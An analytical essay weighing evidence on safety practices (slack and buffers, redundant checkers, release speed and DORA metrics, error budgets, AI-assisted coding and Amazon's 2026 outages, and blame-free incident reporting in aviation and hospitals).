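Injury rates at American companies fell by 11–15% after private equity firms bought them, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. These firms buy companies to improve and resell them, and have a reputation for cutting costs. A 2018 draft of the research, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw), found the fall only at companies that had been listed on the stock market, not at those already privately owned. The draft links the improvement to relief from pressure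 for short-term results, which suggests that efficient owners can make work safer if they are patient.

The stock market isn't wholly bad for safety, though. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2023) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and attributed this to closer attention from the media and regulators. Private equity owners want to sell the company, which gives them another reason to prevent injuries. In the final version of their buyout study, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) report that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market.

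Hospitals, however, became less safe for patients after private equity firms bought them, according to a study described in HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*. Infections caught in hospital were declining nationally at the time. The researchers suspected understaffing. Death rates were slightly lower than at comparison hospitals, possibly because the purchased hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. The harm here falls on patients, and a buyer may notice an infected patient less readily than an injured employee who can't work.

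### Buffers that hide faults

Lean production, which Toyota developed for making cars, treats spare stock as a danger in itself. Suppose one machine makes 100 parts an hour and the next worker takes them from a queue of 500. If the machine starts making bad parts, the first one reaches the worker five hours later, when the machine has made about 500 more. With a queue of ten parts, the worker finds the fault after six minutes. Managers who gradually reduce the queue also discover which machines break down often, because each breakdown now stops the next worker.

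Time slack can hide faults in the same way. An engineer with a free afternoon every week may use it to restart a program that keeps failing, so nobody else learns of the problem. If the engineer had no time for this, others would notice the failures and somebody might fix the cause.

But a lean factory still needs slack time. When a worker stops the line to report a fault, someone has to be free to deal with it, and production has to wait. Lean production removes spare parts but gives workers more opportunity to stop, so it is a poor argument for removing slack time.

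Removing buffers to reveal faults also relies on those faults doing little harm when they appear. A stopped car line costs money, and managers can put some of the stock back if they have removed too much. In the overcrowded hospital that Cook and Rasmussen described, the missing buffer was an empty bed, and patients were at risk while staff discovered how much they had needed it. Hazardous organisations can get some of the benefit without removing the buffer, by recording each time they use it and investigating any recurring use.

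### Checkers who rely on each other

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards might mean less security, for three reasons. A weakness the guards share can defeat the whole force, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

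One such weakness is a guard who secretly helps thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a guard, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance. Extra equipment can also backfire, as Perrow warned. In the 1980s, Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* made a similar argument about reactor safety devices.

The second problem, which Sagan calls social shirking, is that people check less carefully when they trust someone else to check, as Hollnagel's engineer and reviewer do. Shirking has to be severe before an extra checker does harm. Suppose one person working alone misses 10% of faults. Two equally careful people will together miss 1%, if their misses are independent. If each relaxes and misses 20%, they will together miss 4%. The pair does worse than the person working alone only if each misses more than about 32%.

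That calculation favours redundancy because it assumes that the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If they have the same training and read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same faults. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second checker adds nothing and any relaxation means that more faults are missed.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a simple security system to test Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. The simulation supported two of them, including the shared weakness. This shows that extra guards can backfire under plausible assumptions, but not how often they do at real sites.

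Managers can reduce these problems by giving each checker a different method and sole responsibility for part of the work. They can also plant known faults to find out who is looking carefully, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. On aircraft carriers, the people watching a task could see each other and speak up immediately, which made it harder to leave the work to someone else. The objection is also much weaker against time slack, because giving one named reviewer an extra day to examine a design doesn't give that reviewer anyone else to rely on.

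### Spare capacity that gets used up

When an organisation creates slack for safety, production may soon take it over. Cook and Rasmussen quoted this as the "law of stretched systems", and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has long argued similarly. According to Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with surprises, and advised the investigation into the loss of *Columbia*.

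Woods (2022), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that NASA's attempt to run missions "faster, better, cheaper" in the 1990s made its systems increasingly brittle. A brittle system works well within its usual limits but fails suddenly when pushed past them. Woods points to three failures in space exploration in 1999, followed by the *Columbia* accident in 2003. This evidence leaves out the cheap missions that succeeded, as accident histories usually do.

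Growth can use up slack without anyone deciding to cut it. In the earlier queueing example, a safety team with capacity for ten incidents a week received five. If reports increase by 2% a month as the organisation expands, the team will receive 9.5 a week in less than three years, and investigations will take ten times as long on average. If the team is doubled at that point, it will be 95% busy again in about three more years.

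The temporary margin may even increase the eventual harm. Managers who see an idle safety team may take on more hazardous work because the team seems able to handle it. Once the team is fully occupied, the organisation has as little margin as before but is doing more hazardous work.

Slack is still useful while it exists, because a team that is already fully occupied has little to offer in an emergency. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) examines how systems keep working when events challenge them, and does not recommend doing without slack. But slack is difficult to keep. An organisation can protect it by limiting how busy its safety staff may be and slowing production when they reach that limit, which is more demanding than approving a fixed number of posts. Outsiders can also help. British nuclear operators, for example, now have to convince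 a regulator before they make large staff cuts, though this does not stop them from giving the remaining staff more to do.

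## Does slower release make software more reliable?

A reactor's owner may see few serious failures in a decade, but a software company can change its product several times a day and often learns within minutes whether a change has broken something. Many software teams have concluded from this experience that releasing more often makes their systems more reliable, which seems to count against deliberate delay.

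### Measuring speed and stability

Much of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that grew out of surveys begun in 2013 and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and included five measures of how their teams release software. "Production" here means the live system that customers use.

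| Measure | What it means | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often new code goes into production | 23% at least once a day |
| Lead time for changes | Time from when a developer adds a change to the shared code until it runs in production | 24% under a day |
| Recovery time | Time needed to restore service after a failed release | 57% under a day |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 38% said more than 16% |
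| Rework rate | Share of releases that were unplanned fixes for bugs users had met | 47% said more than 16% |

DORA counts the first three as throughput, or speed, and the last two as instability. A team that breaks its product every week but repairs it within minutes therefore scores well on recovery and badly on stability.

### Fast teams and outside approval

For years, DORA found that the fastest teams were also the most stable. In its 2019 survey, the best group released software 208 times as often as the worst, and its changes failed one-seventh as often. In the 2024 survey, however, the second-fastest group reported that 20% of its changes failed, compared with 10% in the third-fastest group.

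The 2025 survey sorted teams into seven profiles. Two of them, covering about 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. But another 15% of respondents were in teams that released slowly, had stable systems, made good products and reported little burnout. A further 7% were in slow, unstable teams. The fast, stable teams show that the trade-off is avoidable, but a particular team might still gain something by slowing down.

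DORA's findings on approval challenge the idea of productive friction more directly. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who ran the early surveys, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that teams released less often, took longer over each change and recovered more slowly from failures when a manager or committee outside the team had to approve changes. These teams' changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. In the 2019 survey, organisations with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and researchers again found no sign that approval reduced failures.

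A likely reason is that an outside committee sees dozens of changes in a meeting and knows little about any of them. This adds friction without slack, because nobody has time to find a fault. Review by a colleague who knows the code did not have the same poor record.

Organisations often create approval committees after a serious failure, so the committees may oversee the most fragile systems. If those systems fail only as often as other organisations' systems, the committees may be preventing some failures. The same problem affected the spending figures for troubled nuclear plants, and a survey taken at one moment cannot resolve it.

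### Why small changes help

Teams that release often usually make each release small. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking the product. If it releases them one at a time, it can expect one failure, and its change failure rate will be about 1%. If it releases them all together, it can still expect one fault, but the chance that the single release fails is:

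1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Part of the link between speed and stability in DORA's surveys may come from how failure is measured. The change failure rate is the share of releases that fail, and a large release has more chances to fail than a small one, even when the code is equally good.

Small releases also have advantages. When a single change breaks the product, the team knows what to undo. If the team releases 100 changes together and one is faulty, undoing the release also removes the 99 good ones, and someone has to search for the bad one. An engineer who can reliably reproduce the fault can find the change that caused it in about seven tests, by halving the number of remaining changes each time. A fault that appears only under real traffic may take days to trace. The 100 changes also form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact unexpectedly, whereas a team that releases one change at a time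 adds each one to a system it has already seen working.

Teams that release quickly also have many checks that slow each change, but most are automated. Automated tests run on every change, and many companies first release a change to perhaps 1% of their users, then wait briefly before releasing it to everyone. Suppose a service gets a million requests an hour and a new fault breaks one request in 10,000. A full release would cause 100 failures an hour, while a release to 1% of users would cause one. The smaller release gives engineers a chance to catch the fault while few requests are failing, although at that rate they might not notice it for several hours.

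The DORA surveys have weaknesses that more data would not fix. Respondents estimate their own team's speed and failures, and may overestimate how well it does on both. DORA mentions an experiment by the AI evaluation group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. People who volunteer for the surveys may also be unusually interested in modern methods. Most of the failures respondents have in mind are also ones a team can repair the same day.

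### Firefox's move to rapid releases

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has years of crash records, which do not depend on anyone's memory. Firefox 4 came out in March 2011, more than a year after the previous major version. Starting with Firefox 5 in June 2011, Mozilla released a new version about every six weeks.

In a 2012 paper, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Foutse Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox versions from before and after Mozilla switched to rapid releases. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But when the rapid-release versions crashed, they crashed sooner after the browser started. Early research also found that Mozilla fixed a smaller share of reported bugs after the switch.

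In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013), Mika Mäntylä and colleagues studied how testing changed when Mozilla switched to rapid releases. Their data covered 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests, across five traditional releases and nine rapid ones. Before the switch, testers ran the whole set of tests for each release. Afterwards they ran a narrower selection and examined the features most likely to break more closely. Mozilla struggled to keep a large community of volunteer testers on the new schedule and had to hire more contractors. The faster schedule therefore needed more paid testing time, which is some evidence that releasing faster did not remove the need for slack.

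Although Mozilla had shortened the interval between releases to six weeks, each change still waited 12 weeks or more before it reached ordinary users. A new feature spent time in the daily development version, then about six weeks in each of two test versions. A company that copies only the short interval between releases will miss the testing that finds bugs.

Firefox is one product, and Mozilla changed other things in the same period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the schedule. I would still be surprised if rapid releases had done serious harm that does not appear in these records.

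### Google's error budget

Google makes the amount of friction depend on how often a service has recently failed. Its engineers described the method, called an error budget, in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. A team first decides how reliable its service needs to be. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service may fail for:

0.1% × 30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes

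An hour in which 10% of requests fail uses six minutes of the allowance. While some of the 43 minutes remain, developers may release as often as they like. Once the allowance is gone, releases stop, except for urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. A total outage of six hours would use up more than eight months' allowance.

Stopping releases makes sense because changes cause so many failures. Google's engineers attributed roughly 70% of their outages to changes in a live system. The error budget also sets in advance when managers will postpone a launch. However, finished changes pile up during the stop, and releasing them all together carries the risk that small releases avoid.

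Rasmussen wanted people to see where the boundary of safe operation lies, and an error budget makes that boundary visible for ordinary outages. It also takes account of people's tendency to use up any spare margin. Chubby, one of Google's internal services, was so dependable that other teams began to build systems that could not cope without it. Google's engineers therefore switched it off on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not used up its error budget, which exposed those systems during a short, planned outage.

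The same book describes a limit that protects slack in reliability engineers' time. They may spend at most half of it on tickets, emergencies and manual work. If a service needs more than that, some of the work goes back to its developers, which gives them a reason to make the service less troublesome.

An error budget works only if failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. If a company will accept one disaster in 10,000 years, a month without one is almost no evidence that it is meeting its target.

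### More code from AI, and more failures

AI tools have made it much quicker to write a change, but somebody still has to check it. DORA's 2024 survey estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. By 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but it was still associated with more instability, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) also noted.

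These results compare people who use and trust AI to different degrees, so they do not prove that AI caused the failures. They are also quickly going out of date. In DORA's mid-2025 survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI agents that make changes without direct oversight.

DORA found no sign that AI use reduced the harm from unstable releases, which were still associated with worse products and more burnout. It was testing a common defence of the extra failures, that faster work lets teams repair them before they matter.

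Comments from 1,110 Google engineers suggest how the failures arise. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report that engineers often used the time AI saved them on writing code to check what it had written. Much of the burden fell on reviewers, because an author could produce a huge change in minutes but a colleague still had to read every line. As with the safety team's queue of incidents, waits grow steeply once reviewers are nearly always busy, and reviewers may be tempted to skim. Baolin and Harvey recommend keeping changes small and having AI tools criticise the code before it reaches a reviewer.

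Coupling seems to matter as well. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams with loosely coupled systems and quick feedback benefit from AI, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes see little or no gain. According to DORA, Adidas teams with loosely coupled systems and quick feedback became 20–30% more productive in a trial of AI tools. But that figure counts output such as code changes, and more changes overload the reviewers.

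DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats the instability as a temporary effect of learning and says that testing and approval must expand to handle the extra code. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's sample calculation assumes the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, which costs a hypothetical company $344,000 in downtime. Because the rise is assumed, it does not add to the survey evidence.

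Records from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, give some support to the idea that the trouble is temporary. CircleCI analysed 28 million automated runs, according to Thoughtworks, a consultancy. Activity rose by 59% in a year, but the success rate on the main branch, the shared version that teams release from, was only 70.8%, the lowest in five years. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the success rate had recovered and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. Most teams were still not delivering software any faster, because unfinished work was piling up.

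A failed run at this stage usually means that a test caught a fault before it reached customers. The CircleCI figures therefore measure how often tests caught faults, and the rate of failures in production could have followed a different trend.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site broke down for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", Fortune (2026) reported. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

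AI's role in the outages is disputed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw a later version of the note that no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

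The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon's statement covers about a week of incidents, while the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Neither shows that AI-written code took down the shopping site in March. But Amazon says that an AI tool gave the wrong advice, a person trusted it, and no later safeguard contained the error.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a separate disruption in December 2025 after someone misconfigured access permissions. Amazon said this could have happened with any tool, according to GeekWire.

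Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of infrastructure for Amazon's shopping site, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be true, because the reset as described applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

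DORA's older findings suggest that the reset would help if the reviewers knew the code and had time to read it. They may not have had enough time. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and some engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left them with more incidents to handle, though Amazon disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reset worked without failure rates from before and after it.

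Amazon still supported using AI after the outages. In an October 2026 memo, its senior engineers told colleagues that AI would be at the centre of software engineering (published in Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They also called counts of AI use and code changes deeply flawed measures, and said systems could become more complex if managers turned these counts into targets.

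### Failures that nobody can undo

Amazon could restore its shopping site, and most of the evidence for fast release comes from failures of this kind. A simple formula shows why that matters. If a release fails with probability p, the expected loss is:

p × (h × R + K)

Here h is the harm done in each hour of failure, R is the number of hours until recovery, and K is the harm that remains after recovery.

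Suppose p is 2%, an hour of failure costs $50,000 and K is zero. Cutting the recovery time from four hours to 15 minutes reduces the expected loss from $4,000 to $250. An extra review that halves the chance of failure would then save only $125, which is less than the reviewer's time is worth. Now suppose a failure also does $10 million of permanent harm. Faster recovery still saves $3,750, but the expected loss stays above $200,000, and the same review saves about $100,000.

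In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which made those servers malfunction too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and correcting the software could not reverse the trades. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, a step that might have taken a few minutes.

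Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, drew the same distinction in a letter to shareholders published in 2016. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and said people should make them slowly and with wide consultation. He warned that large companies tend to apply the same slow process to decisions they could easily reverse.

Engineers can make some mistakes reversible. A company that keeps deleted files for 30 days can restore them within that time, so it can more safely let its staff work faster. Other harm, such as a leak of private data, is permanent however quickly anyone reacts. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a copy that someone else has downloaded or stolen.

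## Does blame-free investigation reduce accidents?

Even a safety team with time to spare can investigate only the problems it hears about. The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, and Hudson's *Drawing the Line* explains why aviation staff may not report their mistakes. They may fear looking unprofessional, bringing their superiors unwelcome news, or being prosecuted for something they admitted voluntarily. Managers who promise a blame-free review hope to remove these fears.

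More reports do not necessarily lead to more repairs or fewer accidents, although supporters of blame-free investigation often cite a rise in reports as proof that it works. Suppose reports rise from 15 a year to 900, and the safety team can investigate 50 a year. The team has far more reports to choose from, but it completes only 35 more investigations. If one investigation in five leads to a lasting repair, the organisation gains seven repairs a year. Those repairs prevent accidents only if the faults would otherwise have caused some.

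### From a report to a repair

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes one of the best-documented blame-free procedures. Danish air traffic controllers who let two aircraft get too close must report it, and they gain immunity if they do so within 72 hours. The supervisor on duty puts the report in a locked compartment that only the investigators can open. Breaking the guarantee of confidentiality is an offence.

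The investigators build a timeline from radar and voice recordings, then interview the controller face to face. Most investigators still work as controllers, so they know what the job is like. They look for contributing causes, such as a confusing procedure or a late warning, and have at most ten weeks to write a report that recommends changes.

Investigators contact the person who filed a report when they receive it and again when they finish the analysis, according to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information. Twice a year, all air traffic controllers attend briefings on reported events, with radar replays where possible. GAIN warns that without useful feedback, staff come to see reporting as mere paperwork.

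### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Most of these systems are not entirely blame-free. Many organisations aim for a "just culture", in which managers punish recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. For example, they would help a controller who misheard a call sign but might fire one who came to work drunk.

Other cases are harder, such as breaches of what GAIN calls "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident. Two people can break such a rule in the same way, yet only the one who has an accident faces punishment. In a just culture, managers should judge both people by what they did and knew. Staff also often break rules to help their employer. GAIN quotes Hudson's view that most violations come from "a desire to please rather than willfulness".

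In Denmark, people who report an event get no immunity if it was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and people who fail to report can be fined. An employer may still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment, though the controller may not feel much difference.

### The American reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

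The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that pilots would hesitate to confide in an agency that could suspend their licences. Since April 1976, anyone involved in aviation has been able to send NASA a report. Analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and pass on warnings to whoever can act on them.

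The FAA sets out the protection in a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, and in its Advisory Circular 00-46F. The regulation bars the agency from using a report as evidence against anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. The circular covers cases that the FAA learns about in some other way. The agency may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

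- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was unintentional;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of another rule in the previous five years.

This gives pilots a reason to report, since a form that takes a few minutes may save them from a suspension. It also leaves them least protected after the most serious events.

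ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month. Over the system's lifetime, NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports.

NASA says that ASRS reports contributed to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". Its *ASRS Database Online* adds that the agency does not verify the reports.

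The number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of whether flying is becoming safer. Another American reporting programme received fewer reports during 2025, but ACSF, the foundation behind it, cautioned that staff might be taking part less. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), ACSF concludes that its data can be used to identify where risk is concentrated, but not to measure how much the risk has changed.

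### What happened when Denmark protected reporters

Danish pilots and controllers had good reason to distrust their regulator after freedom of information rules forced it to reveal the contents of their reports in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law in 2001.

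In the first year under the new law, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. They reported 40–50 cases of aircraft getting too close, also up from 15. If the true number of such cases stayed the same, about two-thirds had previously gone unreported. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

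The law also made it an offence not to report, so some of the increase may have come from the new duty rather than the protection. The earlier fall in reports followed a loss of confidentiality, which suggests that fear mattered too.

To handle the increase in reports, the air traffic service, Naviair, set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists. The department evaluated all 980 reports a year, or about 19 a week, but thoroughly investigated only the serious ones, such as those of aircraft getting too close to each other, which came in about once a week. A service that promised immunity without hiring anyone would still have received most of the reports, but it would have investigated few of them.

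The best Danish evidence that reports can lead to fewer dangerous events comes from runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission. The reports showed that the problem mainly affected private flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002.

| Year | Runway incursions in Danish private aviation |
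|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The jump in 2003 may mean that the campaign made pilots more likely to report incursions. The later fall is encouraging, and it probably doesn't mean people had stopped reporting, since the regulator still received an average of about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. But Christensen doesn't give the number of flights. The regulator also chose this problem because it stood out, and unusually high numbers often fall without any intervention.

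### Do debriefs improve performance?

The strongest statistical evidence concerns debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which people go over something they have just done. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021) lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 individuals and teams. They report that debriefs improved performance by 25% on average, or by 21% without three extreme results. The average session lasted about 18 minutes, so even a busy team could probably find time for one.

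The 25% figure comes from a difference in performance of 0.67 standard deviations, not a 25% drop in mistakes. If performance follows a bell curve, an average person who has had debriefs does better than about 75% of people who haven't, compared with 50% if debriefs made no difference. That is a large effect, but nobody can convert it into a number of accidents.

Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations. The six from real work showed a similar improvement, 21%. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli advise caution in inferring cause and effect because many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random.

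They also counted a session as a debrief only if it was meant to help people learn rather than to judge them, and they compared these sessions with no debrief. Their analysis is therefore good evidence for reviewing work, but it can't show that blame-free reviews are better than reviews that assign blame. They argue for the non-punitive approach from other research, which found that people share less information when they expect punishment.

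The evidence that debriefs save lives is weaker. ILCOR, an international body that reviews resuscitation research, mentions studies in which debriefs using clinical data were associated with better survival after cardiac arrest.

### Better wards that reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units and found the opposite. Detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. She concluded that the count depends on two things:

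detected errors = actual errors × share of errors that come to light

Suppose a strict unit makes 100 errors and records 20% of them, while an open unit makes 60 and records 70%. The records would show 20 errors in the strict unit and 42 in the open one, so a hospital director who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the strict unit was safer.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that the units did differ in this way. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. A nurse who had made an error in a punitive unit said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

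Eight units are too few to show whether the open ones also made fewer errors or only hid fewer. Infection Control Today reports that a larger study, of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals, linked comfort in reporting errors with safer practice and fewer errors. More open teams should report a larger share of their errors, so a lower count is some evidence that they made fewer. But the study relied on a survey, and teams that make few errors may find it easier to be open about them.

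### Root cause analysis in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large network of hospitals that investigate serious events using a method called root cause analysis. A team from several professions works out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* says that the teams also examine near misses and focus on systems and processes rather than individual performance.

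A review that PSNet summarises found ten retrospective studies of whether these investigations prevented similar events in VA settings. All ten reported improvements after hospitals carried out the recommendations, but they measured success in different ways.

Studies that only compare the periods before and after an investigation tend to overstate its benefit. A hospital ward that usually has two patient falls a month is most likely to investigate after a month with six. The next month will probably be better even if the team changes nothing. Researchers can allow for this by also following similar wards that did not investigate.

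Reports can also increase while investigations decrease. Between 2010 and 2014, the number of root cause analyses that VA hospitals completed fell from 1,862 to 1,523 a year, while reports of adverse events rose by 7%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Officials suggested that hospitals might be using other methods of investigation, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the VA had not analysed why the number of analyses fell.

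The quality of the remedies matters as much as the number of investigations. The VA classifies remedies as stronger, intermediate or weaker. Changing a connector so that it no longer fits the wrong tube is a stronger remedy, because it works even when a nurse is tired. Training and new written policies are weaker, because they depend on people remembering them.

*Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 investigations at one American medical institution. The investigators proposed 731 solutions. Training was the most common type, at 20%, and another 15% were reminders to follow existing policy. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations. Training probably appeals to investigators because they can arrange it within weeks without persuading another department to buy anything.

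### Just culture programmes with little effect

Most American hospitals say they have adopted a just culture. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 hospitals, of which 211 had adopted it. More than half of the hospitals believed it had helped, according to HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*. But Edwards found no association between adopting a just culture and a hospital's public quality ratings.

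Staff in American hospitals had not noticed much change either. Physician's Weekly (2018) reported that just over half felt their mistakes counted against them, and only 45% thought their hospital responded to errors without punishment. Managers' ratings were about 20% higher than other staff's. Similarly, managers at NASA denied the schedule pressure that their workers described.

Only 25 of the 270 hospitals listed self-reporting among the three main ways they found cases to review. Many hospitals may have adopted the policy on paper without persuading staff to report. If so, the study is weaker evidence against a just culture itself than against merely announcing one. Public quality ratings also depend on many other things, and could easily fail to reflect a small improvement in safety.

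Even when staff feel safer speaking up, they may not report more events. *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* describes a hospital unit where training left staff more willing to raise concerns and less afraid of individual blame, but the number of reported events did not increase.

The newest review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026), covers 44 studies published since 2021. Health workers generally suffered less distress after an incident if their employer supported them and did not punish them. Only five of the studies measured other safety-related outcomes, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents.

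### Nurses with no time to fix the cause

Some hospital staff have no time to do the work that a review is supposed to start. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were "problems", such as missing drugs, broken equipment or the wrong food for a diabetic patient.

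The nurses worked around 93% of the problems without telling anyone who could remove the cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took some from another unit, which may then have run short itself. Tucker and Edmondson counted the other 7% of responses as attempts to deal with the cause, a category that included simply mentioning the problem to someone responsible.

Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with these failures. Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Hospitals had staffed the units so tightly that nurses had no slack for anything beyond immediate care.

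Suppose a nurse loses five minutes per shift to a missing supply, and two hours of phone calls would solve the problem for good. The time saved would make up for the calls after 24 shifts, or after eight days if three nurses a day have the same problem. But no nurse has two free hours, so the problem stays. This is a small example of the capability trap, and promising not to blame anyone would not change it.

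Spare time alone might not have been enough either. Nurses took pride in solving problems by themselves, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected it. One said that nurses on her floor had stopped making suggestions because nobody seemed to listen. The researchers recommend that managers be present for part of every shift, help solve problems and act on suggestions. These steps may benefit patients, since PSNet reports that encouraging front-line staff such as nurses to recommend changes was associated with fewer medication errors and falls.

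### Postmortems in software

Software companies adapted blame-free review for outages and call it a postmortem. Google's engineers describe their version in *Site Reliability Engineering*. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any data loss or a user-visible outage that exceeds a set length. The engineers then record what happened, how it affected users, how they responded, what caused it and what still needs to be fixed. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team shares the final version widely.

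Readers are more likely to blame someone when a report says "An engineer deleted the customer database" than when it says "The tool deleted a live database without asking for confirmation". The second wording describes the same event and also suggests a repair.

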